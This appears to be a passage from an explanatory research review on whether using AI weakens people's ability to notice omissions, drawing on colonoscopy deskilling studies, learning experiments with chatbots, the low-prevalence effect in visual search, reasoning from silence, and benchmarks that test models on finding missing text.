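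Doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of the earlier colonoscopies and 22.4% of the later ones, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience, so the drop can't be explained by doctors never having learned the skill. Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that they had expected a small effect, and that a drop this large suggested "a genuine change in behavior".

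The detection rate doesn't show what share of the patients' adenomas the doctors found, because nobody knows how many the patients had. A fall in the rate could mean that the doctors missed more or that there were fewer to find. The study was also observational, so anything else that changed between the two periods could have contributed.

Patients in the second period were slightly younger (a median of 59 compared with 62), which lowers the chance of an adenoma, but more of them were men (45% compared with 38%), which raises it. When the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower after the software was introduced. They could not adjust fully for the reason for each colonoscopy, because it was missing from the records of more than a third of the patients.

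The centers also did more diagnostic colonoscopies in the second period, 1,382 with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. Poland had suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, which made room for more people from the waiting lists. The doctors' total workload may not have risen that much, since some of these procedures replaced screening ones that the study didn't count. But people from a waiting list may differ from earlier patients in ways that age and sex don't capture. The records also didn't include how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, which would have helped show whether they were rushing.

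On days when the software was running, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the 28.4% from before it was introduced. Detection could have fallen both with and without the software because the later patients had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the software partly made up for a decline in doctors' unaided detection. The figures fit either explanation, and the gap between days with and without AI is small enough to be chance.

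*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) relays a further objection, that if the doctors had lost skill, other measures of detection should also have declined significantly, and they did not. This objection is weaker than it sounds because the study could have missed real declines in those measures. The average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about the same proportional drop as in the main result, but the study was too small to rule out chance. The number of advanced adenomas barely changed (0.062 and 0.063), but these are so rare that the confidence interval still allows for a fall of nearly half.

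The drop was also uneven. The five female doctors' detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the fourteen male doctors' rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could be due to chance. On these figures, the women account for about two-thirds of the overall drop, although they did about a quarter of the colonoscopies. The researchers acknowledge that the steep falls at the two centers with the highest starting rates may partly be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by results closer to the average.

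Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) responded in the same journal with a letter, also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They argue that people who hand part of a task to a tool may shift their attention to other parts. For example, a doctor using software that watches for growths might concentrate on exposing the whole bowel wall. That shift could be sensible, but it doesn't easily explain this result, because exposing more of the wall should help a doctor find more adenomas. In a reply printed with the letter, Budzyń, Romańczyk and their colleague Yuichi Mori were more cautious than they had been in the press. They called their study hypothesis-generating and asked for trials with proper control conditions to find out whether the effect is real.

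### What happened when the software was removed

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a later study in Norway, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without the software and then with it, and then stopped using it altogether. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp they judged to be 5 mm or larger.

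| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with more than 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the software was removed than before it was introduced. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval for the final rate runs from roughly 23% to 31%. A five-point drop is therefore still possible, but a drop as large as the adjusted Polish figure would have taken them to about 21%, which is outside the interval.

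The Norwegian study had no group that worked without AI throughout, so improvement with practice could have hidden a loss of skill. This matters most for the less experienced doctors, whose final phase came about 17 months after their first. Three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in that phase. The study's measure also excludes polyps under 5 mm, which may be the ones doctors miss when they search less carefully. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may never have relied on it.

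Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days and may have got used to its marks, while the Norwegian doctors had returned to working without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any decline may disappear some time after doctors stop using the software. In that case, habit or attention would explain the decline better than lost skill.

They also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without the software did not decline, though that study has the same problem with improvement over time. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, even found better results in later colonoscopies among trainees who had learned with the software, but they studied only six doctors. In October 2026, *Augmentation or erosion* reported that its search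 for evidence of deskilling among clinicians found only one direct example, the Polish study.

### Giving up after ten minutes of help

Randomized experiments avoid the problem of changing patients, but most of them are very short. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people recruited online, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. The researchers gave a randomly chosen group GPT-5 in a sidebar, and the rest worked without it. GPT-5 already had the solutions, so participants could type "answer?" and get one immediately. After about ten minutes, the researchers removed it without warning and gave everyone three more problems, which they could skip.

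The table gives the results for those last three problems. The final column divides the problems people solved by those they attempted.

| Experiment | Group | Solved | Skipped | Solved, of those attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: fractions | AI earlier | 57% | 20% | 71% |
| | No AI | 74% | 11% | 83% |
| 2: fractions | AI earlier | 71% | 10% | 79% |
| | No AI | 77% | 7% | 83% |
| 3: reading | AI earlier | 76% | 8% | 83% |
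| | No AI | 89% | 1% | 90% |

The people who had used AI solved fewer problems in all three experiments. They also skipped more, but that difference was not statistically significant in the second experiment.

The first experiment exaggerates the gap between the groups. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, but people with GPT-5 could meet that threshold by copying its answers. This removed about 26% of the group without AI but only 3% of the group with it, so more people who struggled with fractions stayed in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers screened everyone with a short test beforehand. They also gave the comparison group a sidebar that disappeared, in case the change of screen was distracting. The gap was 6 percentage points in this experiment, down from 17 in the first.

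Ten minutes with a chatbot is very unlikely to make adults forget how to add fractions. The comparison group may have done better partly because they had just practiced by solving the earlier problems themselves. The AI group probably also made less effort, since pay didn't depend on correct answers and working them out may feel tedious after getting them instantly. Skipped problems don't explain the whole gap, because the AI group also got more of their attempted problems wrong, but low effort could have caused some of those errors too. An experiment that paid for correct answers in the final round could help separate effort from ability.

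How people used the AI also seems to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the comparison group. But people chose how to use the AI, and the 12% who said they hadn't used it at all solved 89%, well above the comparison group, perhaps because they were already good at fractions or enjoyed them. Similarly, the people who asked for answers may have been less able or less keen to begin with, although the groups' scores on a short test beforehand did not differ significantly.

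Liu and colleagues tested everyone immediately, so they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days. They cite an experiment by Barcaui in which undergraduates who had used AI for coursework had lasting losses in performance, but the task was different.

### Learning less in the first place

Other randomized trials gave AI to people who were still learning the skill. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes one at a large high school in Turkey. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group practiced with textbooks and class notes, a second with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, and a third with a version designed as a tutor.

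KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than a group using textbooks, then scored 17% lower on a test without AI. If the textbook group had averaged 60 points on that test, the chatbot group would have averaged about 50. Students with an AI tutor that gave hints without revealing the answer solved 127% more practice problems than the textbook group and then did about as well on the test.

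The students with the ordinary chatbot learned less than classmates who had practiced by themselves, which is never-skilling on a small scale. They had not necessarily become worse at mathematics than before the sessions. The tutor prevented that loss, but its users' large advantage in practice didn't carry over to the test. Practice scores with either chatbot are therefore a poor guide to unaided ability. The published results don't show how long the gap lasted.

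Rismanchian and colleagues, who found that students spent less time on mathematics problems they could paste into a chatbot, also looked at what students remembered, using 6,698 answers from supervised placement tests where students could not use AI. In the nearly three years after ChatGPT's release, the odds of a correct answer on word problems fell by 25% relative to graph problems, which are harder to paste. The corresponding fall in scores is smaller. For example, students who had previously got 60% of the word problems right would now get about 53% right. On unsupervised tests the relative odds rose, as expected if students were using AI.

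This study is weaker evidence of cause than a randomized trial because the researchers didn't know which students had used AI, and the estimate is imprecise. But it covers years of ordinary studying, and its result is in the same direction as the Turkish experiment's. The students probably learned less than earlier students did. The study didn't track whether individuals forgot material they had once known.

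A trial with programmers comes closer to testing whether people can check AI's work. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to write code with Trio, a set of Python tools that was new to them. The researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without an AI assistant for up to 35 minutes, then gave them all a quiz without AI. The engineers knew a quiz was coming, but the researchers had also encouraged them to work quickly.

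The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%. The AI group's score was therefore about 25% lower, a larger gap than the 17% loss in the Turkish school. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, and that difference could be due to chance.

The gap was widest on debugging, meaning finding errors in code and working out their causes. Anthropic attributes this to the engineers without AI running into more errors and learning to find faults by fixing them. Four engineers who repeatedly asked the AI to debug or check their code averaged 24% on the quiz, while seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%. These groups are tiny and the engineers chose their own approach, so the comparison can't show that asking only about concepts led to the higher scores.

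Debugging is more like noticing an omission than solving fractions is, because some bugs are missing code, such as a step to close a file after use. Anthropic's published results don't separate these from bugs where the code is wrong, and the quiz came straight after the task. Still, the results suggest that people who let AI fix their mistakes may learn less about where mistakes occur. The same could apply to omissions. If a nursing student writes a patient leaflet without AI and leaves out the drug interactions, a teacher's correction may help the student remember to look for them next time. A student whose AI draft already includes them doesn't have that experience.

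### People who kept what they learned with AI

People who lose access to AI can still perform better than they did before they had it. Riva and colleagues describe a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues of 5,172 customer-support agents whose company gave them an AI assistant. The agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average with the assistant, and they kept part of that gain during outages. The assistant had learned from the company's best agents, so the others may have learned from its suggestions how to handle common problems.

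That is good evidence, from months of real work, against the idea that relying on AI always weakens people. But the study measured productivity, which doesn't show whether agents who learned from an assistant's suggestions also learned to leave out whatever the suggestions left out.

Riva and colleagues also describe a test closer to reviewing a text, a randomized experiment by Autor and colleagues with 133 patent lawyers at 11 firms. AI improved the lawyers' drafting, especially among junior lawyers. Three months later, the lawyers marked up a draft without AI. Those who had used AI did better than the others, but the benefit was concentrated among senior lawyers, and junior lawyers showed no average gain. The senior lawyers may have known enough to learn from the AI's suggestions, just as knowledgeable readers in the bicycle experiment could think of features that a description left out.

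The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* describes a randomized trial in which law students who used AI early in an assignment did better later, even after losing access to it. The students had to combine legal sources on an unfamiliar subject and then apply the rules. Midwest Frontier AI points out in a review of the trial that the comparison group also used AI, but only as an editor at the end. The trial therefore compares two ways of using AI more than it compares AI with no AI.

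*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison. Undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay under supervision, some with AI and some without. Those who used AI scored higher on a test they took without it, by 0.27 standard deviations according to Riva and colleagues. They still scored higher a week later, but by less. The advantage lasted among students who had used AI as a tutor but faded among those who had it write for them, although here too the students chose how to use it.

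The results may differ from those in the Turkish school because the AI took over different work. Contractor and Reyes found that students with AI spent less time writing and more time reading and searching for information. This extra reading and searching helped them on the test, which was about the topic. In the Turkish school, the ordinary chatbot replaced the problem-solving that students would later have to do alone. The effect on noticing omissions may also depend on which work the AI takes over. A pharmacist who uses AI to tidy sentences still has to think about what a patient needs to know, but one who lets it decide what goes in the leaflet gets less practice at the judgment needed to notice a gap.

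Several other experiments found little change in either direction:

- *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports a randomized experiment in which people who had used AI did no worse on a follow-up without it, and less educated participants did slightly better. The follow-up came immediately and didn't require them to use the same skills on a new task.
- *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) tested people on a board game. Those who had played with AI help did not reliably do better afterward than those who hadn't, but they rated their own success in the unaided rounds more highly.
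- *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites work by Karny and colleagues in which AI helped people while they had it, with no detectable loss or gain of skill afterward.

The board-game result is a reason to be cautious about relying on people's own reports. Someone who feels more successful without having improved has less reason to look for what they missed.

### What calculators can and can't tell us

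Worries about earlier tools have often been unfounded. Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' operational and problem-solving skills. This body of evidence is much larger than the early experiments on chatbots, and it makes it less plausible that using a helpful tool causes a general decline in ability.

A calculator leaves a student with more of the work than a chatbot does. A student using a calculator to find the cost of carpeting a room must still realize that the length and width matter, and will get a wrong answer if they leave out the width. A chatbot can choose the facts as well as do the arithmetic. Margondai and colleagues similarly hypothesize that older tools took over storage and calculation, while generative AI takes over composition. Their hypothesis is fairly convincing for noticing omissions,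 because choosing what belongs in an answer is part of composing it.

Evidence on other tools is also mixed. Margondai and colleagues describe research in which people who habitually used GPS had a steeper decline in spatial memory over three years. They also cite work by Casner and colleagues, who found that automation left pilots' manual flying skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. Noticing an omission is more like these abilities than like manual flying. By contrast, an analysis of 57 studies with more than 400,000 older adults found less cognitive impairment among people who used technology, though healthier people may be more likely to keep using it.

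### Why surveys can't show a decline

Much of the public worry about AI and thinking comes from one-time surveys. Riva and colleagues describe one by Gerlich, whose published article has since received a correction. Among 666 people, those who used AI more tended to score lower on critical thinking, and greater cognitive offloading statistically accounted for much of the link. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) found that the science and engineering students who used AI most reported the least reflection, the least need to understand the material and the least critical thinking.

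A survey that questions each person once can't show whether their ability has declined. The heaviest users may rely on chatbots because they already disliked effortful thinking. Lack of time could also explain both heavy AI use and little reflection, for example in a student with two jobs. Even if AI is the cause, people may be describing how they work with it, as the knowledge workers in Lee's survey were, rather than what they could do without it. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), which reviews this research, acknowledges that such surveys don't establish a loss of skill.

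### Nobody has tested omissions in text

No published study appears to have measured whether people who have used AI become worse at spotting omissions in a text when they later work without it. The colonoscopy studies measured whether doctors found growths that nothing had marked for them. This requires an active search, but doctors know what they are looking for, and it is visible on the screen. The experiments on fractions, algebra and reading measured correct answers. The patent lawyers did review a text without AI, but according to *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* in the AEA RCT Registry, two independent raters would score such tasks using a rubric, so a better overall score could come from catching more omissions, fixing more errors or writing clearer comments.

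The most relevant research on checking statements is also inconclusive. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* describes a four-week study in which people judged whether claims were true. AI made them more accurate while they used it, but their accuracy before they got AI help in each session didn't detectably improve. Their accuracy on new claims immediately after using AI fell over the weeks. That looks like a growing harm from relying on AI, but the study had no comparison group that worked without it, so boredom or harder claims could have caused the fall. The study also couldn't show whether people noticed missing claims, because they only judged claims they were given.

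*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes a design that could avoid many of these problems. An organization would introduce a checking tool to its teams in random order, and researchers would regularly have everyone take a test without using it. At any given time, some teams would have used the tool for months while others were still waiting for it, so the researchers could separate the effect of using the tool from changes that affected everyone, such as busier clinics.

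A hospital could adapt this design to omissions when it introduces AI scribes. Every few months, doctors would check notes against consultation transcripts without AI, looking for details that had been deliberately left out. The researchers could pay doctors for correct findings in some sessions, to see whether extra effort closes any gap between the teams. They could also switch off the scribes for some doctors and keep testing them, because a decline that disappears after a week without AI matters much less than one that lasts for months.

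## Does scrutiny still matter as models leave out less?

A reader who checks AI answers less as the answers become more complete isn't necessarily getting worse at noticing what is missing. The woman who asked about sertraline has less reason to look up interactions if her chatbot nearly always mentions the dangerous ones. Whether she should stop looking depends on how strongly a reply that mentions no dangerous interactions suggests that there are none.

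### When silence is evidence

In *Having wrong assumptions about news coverage*, the philosopher Sanford Goldberg recalls telling a friend that extreme poverty had fallen greatly around the world over two decades. The friend confidently denied it, reasoning that he would have heard by now if it were true. Goldberg calls this the "no news shortcut". It is often sound, since anyone who hasn't heard that the Eiffel Tower has collapsed can assume it is still standing. It failed the friend because he wrongly assumed that his news sources kept him informed about global poverty.

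Goldberg used the same inference as the title of an academic essay, *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011). *The epistemology of absence-based inference* (Pedersen and Kallestrup, 2013) lists five conditions from Goldberg's work that together make a true belief based on silence reliable enough to count as knowledge. The last column of the table applies them to the woman's question.

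| Condition | What it requires | How it could fail for the woman taking ibuprofen |
|---|---|---|
| Source existence | Some source covers the subject | She asked what to expect, and the chatbot didn't treat that as a question about interactions |
| Reliable coverage | The source would find and report a relevant fact | The chatbot mentions this interaction in only some of its replies |
| Sufficient interval | The source has had time to report the fact | A regulator issued the warning after the model's training ended |
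| Silence | The person has not come across a report | Her pharmacist has already mentioned the risk |
| Receptivity | The person would have noticed a report | The reply warns about "NSAIDs", and she doesn't know that ibuprofen is one |

The higher a chatbot's coverage, the less likely it is that someone who gets no warning is in danger. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot about a new medicine, and 300 of them take something that interacts dangerously with it. With coverage of 0.6, the chatbot warns 180 of the 300 and leaves the warning out for the other 120. The 700 people who face no interaction also get no warning, so 120 of the 820 people without a warning, or about 15%, are in danger. With coverage of 0.95, the chatbot leaves out the warning for only 15 of the 300, so about 2% of those without a warning (15 of 715) are in danger.

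In general, if a relevant fact exists with probability p and the source's coverage is c, the probability that the fact exists after the source has been silent is:

p(1 − c) / (p(1 − c) + 1 − p)

The formula assumes that the source never reports a fact that doesn't exist. The same silence is less reassuring for people whose risk is higher to begin with. If someone takes so many medicines that the chance of an interaction starts at 70%, the risk is still about 10% after a chatbot with coverage of 0.95 mentions no interaction.

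### Knowing how much a model leaves out

When a better model doesn't mention a danger, readers therefore have more reason to believe there isn't one, but only if they have a good idea of the model's coverage. Someone who assumes coverage of 0.95 when the true figure is 0.6 will estimate a 2% chance that an unmentioned danger exists, when the chance is really 15%.

Even a correct average can mislead when coverage varies between kinds of fact. Suppose a chatbot has coverage of 0.99 for nine-tenths of the facts that patients need and 0.59 for the remaining tenth, which includes unusual drug interactions. Its average is 0.95, but when it mentions no unusual interaction, there is still about a 15% chance that one exists. Pedersen and Kallestrup's account has a similar limit. They require a source to provide evidence for a high proportion of the relevant facts, and a source can do that while regularly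 missing one kind of fact.

Readers who judge a chatbot's coverage from experience are also likely to overestimate it. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites an experiment by Papenmeier and colleagues in which people considered a predictive model less accurate when its errors came on tasks described as easy. People evidently learn from blatant mistakes, but they can't learn from an omission they don't notice, so they count an incomplete answer that looks complete as another good one.

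One complete answer is also weak evidence that the next will be complete, because even the leading models can fail on a repeat or close variant of a question they got right. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to answer correctly across repeated tries and closely related versions of a question.

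These figures measure wrong answers, not omissions, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. The researchers also built the test from questions that at least one model had answered wrongly, so it doesn't measure how often models fail on ordinary questions. But a chatbot could be inconsistent in the same way about what it leaves out. It might mention ibuprofen when a patient asks about "side effects and risks" and leave it out when she asks "what to expect".

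### Why rare gaps are easy to miss

Even readers who know how much a model covers may notice a smaller share of its omissions as these become rarer. Psychologists have found this pattern, called the low-prevalence effect, in people searching images for a target. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did.

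Training doesn't remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in radiologists and airport security officers, and others in which drivers were less likely to notice road hazards when these were rare.

Telling people how rare the targets are doesn't remove it either. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analyzed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells as cancerous or healthy without AI help. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed an average of 51.1% of the cancerous ones, even though the researchers had told them the 10% figure beforehand.

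People's catch rate can fall even if they are still just as good at telling the two kinds of image apart. In signal detection terms, they may have kept the same d′ but raised their threshold for reporting a target. That can even be the best way to avoid mistakes. The table shows what a reviewer with a d′ of 2 would do to make as few mistakes as possible, counting false alarms and misses equally.

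| Share of texts with an omission | Best catch rate | Best false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 62% | 4.5% |
| 4% | 28% | 0.5% |

This reviewer misses most of the rare omissions because catching more would raise too many false alarms. But missing a drug interaction is much worse than raising a false alarm. If a miss is ten times as bad, the best catch rate when omissions occur 4% of the time rises from 28% to 71%, and the reviewer should accept a false-alarm rate of about 7.5%. A reviewer whose threshold for flagging omissions drifts upward as they become rare may therefore make fewer but more harmful mistakes.

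Lapses of attention seem to matter as well. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared on either 10% or 50% of trials, and concluded that people miss rare targets mainly because their minds wander. Another cause, described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, is that people who repeatedly answer "nothing there" start to give that answer too quickly.

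The effect has proved hard to reduce. Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven remedies, including making people slow down and having them search in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that improved detection was adding short bursts of searching in which targets were common and people got feedback. It also increased false alarms, as a lower threshold for reporting a target would.

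Epping and colleagues tested a related idea with people who label medical images on a commercial platform. In the images that needed labels, 20% of the cells were cancerous. The platform mixed in practice images with feedback, and the researchers varied the share of cancerous cells in those. People missed fewer cancerous cells when that share was 50% than when it was 20%. Their threshold for calling a cell cancerous apparently depended on the cases they got feedback on as well as the ones they were there to judge.

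None of these experiments asked people to find omissions in a text, so their percentages can't be applied to that task. The effect probably runs in the same direction, since any reviewer who rarely finds a problem has reason to require stronger evidence before flagging one, and has plenty of time for their mind to wander.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

People may also check an AI less carefully when they know it is good. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua) mathematically models a recruiter who can either follow an AI's recommendation or work to find the right answer. The recruiter does that work only when the recommendation leaves enough doubt. The recruiter always checks a useless AI, while a perfect AI makes no mistakes to catch. Between these extremes, a more accurate AI can lead to worse decisions, because the recruiter stops checking while the AI still makes mistakes.

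The same reasoning applies to omissions. Suppose the woman needs five minutes to look up interactions, the check finds any that exist, and she would give up 100 minutes to avoid an interaction she didn't know about. If the chance of one is 15% when the chatbot mentions none, the check is worth 15 minutes to her, so she should make it. At 2%, it is worth only two minutes, and she can reasonably skip it. But if she would give up 1,000 minutes to avoid the interaction, the check is worth 20 minutes even at 2%. Most people would give up far more than 1,000 minutes to avoid a bleeding stomach, so she should still check.

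Dell'Acqua tested the model with 181 professional recruiters, who each judged 44 job applications. The recruiters had to pick candidates with strong mathematical ability, and Dell'Acqua could score their choices because the applications came from real people who had taken a mathematics test. He randomly assigned each recruiter either no AI or an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always. Recruiters knew which kind they had.

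Recruiters with the 85% AI followed its recommendations more often than those with the 75% AI and spent less time on each application. They also judged the candidates slightly less accurately, but the difference was statistically significant only on a measure that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it.

Collins (2024) critiques the study in *Human-AI collaboration* and estimates from its results that recruiters made the right decision 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the weaker AI and 74.4% with the better one. By these estimates, recruiters did better with the high-quality AI than with none, whereas a popular book that Collins quotes reports that they did worse.

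Collins also points out that the better AI would have scored 85% by itself. The recruiters using it lowered that to about 74% by overruling it, so in one sense they relied on it too little. Similarly, Margondai and colleagues report that people and AI working together often do worse than the better of the two would alone, although much of that evidence comes from systems older and simpler than current chatbots.

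Another weakness of the experiment is that Dell'Acqua described the two systems in different words as well as different numbers: the better AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the weaker one had performed "well" and made "some". Collins suspects that any effect came from the wording and doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, but has more confidence in the results on time and effort.

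The study measured commission errors, because the recruiters were given wrong recommendations. Looking for omissions is less likely to spoil a good answer than looking for wrong recommendations. A recruiter who overrules a correct recommendation makes the wrong decision. If a pharmacist adds an unnecessary warning to a good leaflet, the rest of the leaflet is still intact. The warning could do harm if it frightened a patient into stopping a medicine, but human review seems more likely to improve an answer when reviewers can only add to it.

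Research on language models is starting to show how people miss problems that nothing flags. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controlled study of 36 people who supervised an AI agent as it wrote code. They felt confident even as they missed "silent defects", because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a particular fault. Checking only the citations in a chatbot's answer has the same weakness.

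That study covers how people check, but not whether they check less as models improve. To test this, researchers could give two groups AI answers for a few weeks, with an important omission in 20% of one group's answers and 4% of the other's. Both groups would then review the same texts with planted omissions. The first few texts would matter most, because the group used to rare omissions would soon notice that omissions had become common.

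### Fewer caught and fewer left

As models improve, people may end up with more complete information even if they notice a smaller share of omissions. The table uses invented numbers to show the combined effect of fewer omissions and less noticing over 1,000 answers. An important omission occurs in 20% of the older model's answers and 4% of the newer model's.

| | Older model, readers catch half | Newer model, readers catch a tenth | Newer model, readers still catch half |
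|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with an important omission | 200 | 40 | 40 |
| Omissions caught | 100 | 4 | 20 |
| Remaining omissions | 100 (10%) | 36 (3.6%) | 20 (2%) |

The readers' catch rate has fallen from 50% to 10%, yet they miss 36 omissions instead of 100. They would miss 16 fewer if they had stayed as alert as before, but that is a much smaller reduction than the 160 omissions the newer model prevents.

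With these numbers, no decline in noticing could cancel the benefit, because readers who caught nothing would be left with 40 omissions, still fewer than 100. But a decline could cancel a smaller improvement. If the newer model left an important omission in 12% of its answers and readers caught only a tenth of those omissions, 10.8% of answers would have an unnoticed omission, slightly more than before.

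If reviewers become less attentive, the harm is greatest where they had been checking well, and the model has to improve more to make up for it. The physicians in Biro's experiment caught only a third of the flawed drafts. If their AI made a third fewer mistakes, patients would be no worse off even if the physicians stopped checking altogether. The senior radiologists in Gertz's experiment caught 89.3% of the planted errors, so an AI would have to make 89.3% fewer mistakes to make up for losing their checks. Both experiments mixed omissions with other errors, but the arithmetic is the same for either.

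Readers also have to check more answers for each omission they find. If they catch half of the omissions, they have to read ten of the older model's answers for each one they catch, but 50 of the newer model's. It makes sense to concentrate on the answers most likely to be incomplete, if readers can identify them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. Systems with similar average accuracy can therefore need very different amounts of human checking.

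An organization that counts the omissions its staff report could easily overestimate its progress. In the table, the number caught falls by 96%, from 100 to 4, but the number that remain falls by only 64%. Having specialists recheck a random sample of answers from scratch would give a better measure.

### When fewer omissions can do more harm

The calculation treats every omission as equally harmful. If the 36 that remain with the newer model are on average 2.8 times as harmful as the 100 that remained with the older one, the total harm is about the same, and it is greater if they are worse than that. The remaining omissions could be more harmful on average if developers mainly fix the common ones that users complain about and leave those involving unusual dangers that few people notice. They could also be less harmful, since developers have good reason to fix the most dangerous omissions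 first.

Narrow tasks are a likely source of rare but serious omissions. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) describes AI models that leave out safety-critical signals when given a specific task, although they would otherwise report those signals. For example, a model that extracts appointment dates from a hospital letter might not mention that the letter lists two medicines that should never be taken together. A person who reads only the dates would have no reason to open the letter.

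Omissions also become more dangerous when everyone who uses a model gets the same ones. Suppose two pharmacists each ask an AI about the same prescription, and each is left with an important gap 3.6% of the time. If they use different models whose gaps are unrelated, both will have a gap in only about 0.13% of cases, so when one has a gap, the other can usually fill it if they compare notes. If they use the same model and it always leaves out the same fact, comparing notes won't help. Each pharmacist is left with the same number of omissions on average in both cases, so a study that measured only individuals would miss the difference. But once somebody finds a shared gap, the developer can fix it for everyone.

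Adding more reviewers helps only if the organization uses their findings well. When Epping and colleagues combined seven students' judgments by majority vote, the group missed even more of the rare cancerous cells than individual students did. Most students missed the typical cancerous cell, so they outvoted those who had spotted it.

Suppose only one reviewer in ten would notice a particular omission. If seven people review the text independently, a majority will notice it about 0.3% of the time, but at least one person will notice it 52% of the time. An organization should therefore follow up any specific omission that even one reviewer names, which is usually easy because the others can check whether the missing fact matters. The 52% figure assumes that the reviewers miss things for unrelated reasons. If they all learned the subject from the same AI, the seventh reviewer may notice very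 little that the first one missed.

Only experts can recognize some omissions. As models stop making the omissions that ordinary readers can recognize, the ones only experts can recognize will make up a larger share of the rest, and ordinary readers will catch a smaller share however carefully they read. Their catch rate would fall because the task had become harder, not because their ability had declined. They would still be better off with the newer model, as the table shows, even if they caught nothing. But expert review would become more valuable compared with asking every user to be careful. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, the benefit of the weaker AI came mostly from experienced recruiters, who were better at improving on its recommendations.

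Longer answers could offset the improvement in coverage. If an answer needs five important facts and the model includes each with a probability of 95%, independently of the others, about 23% of answers will lack at least one. Suppose a newer model includes each fact with a probability of 99.5%, but people now ask it for complete treatment plans that need 50 facts. About 22% of the plans will lack at least one, although the model leaves out individual facts only a tenth as often. A long plan also makes Goldberg's receptivity condition harder to meet, because a patient who skims ten pages may think the plan doesn't mention ibuprofen when the warning is on page seven.

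## Can software point out what is missing?

A reviewer who rarely finds an omission may start to skim, but a program can check the thousandth answer in the same way as the first. Simply asking a second AI model whether the first one's answer is missing anything works poorly. Researchers have done better with programs that identify the important facts in a source document and look for each one in the AI's text. These programs still miss many omissions or give the reader a lot to check.

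### Finding the missing lines of a poem

Finding what is missing should be easiest when the model can see both the complete text and the cut version. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) removed about one line in ten from poems, lists of numbers and proposed changes to computer code, then asked 14 models to list the missing lines. They scored the lists with F1, which reaches 100 only if a model names every missing line and nothing else. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71.2, and no model scored above 40 on the code changes.

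Models found added text far more easily than missing text. When the researchers inserted lines from Harry Potter books into the poems, three of the models scored close to 99.5 at finding them. The same three scored between 30 and 74 at finding missing lines.

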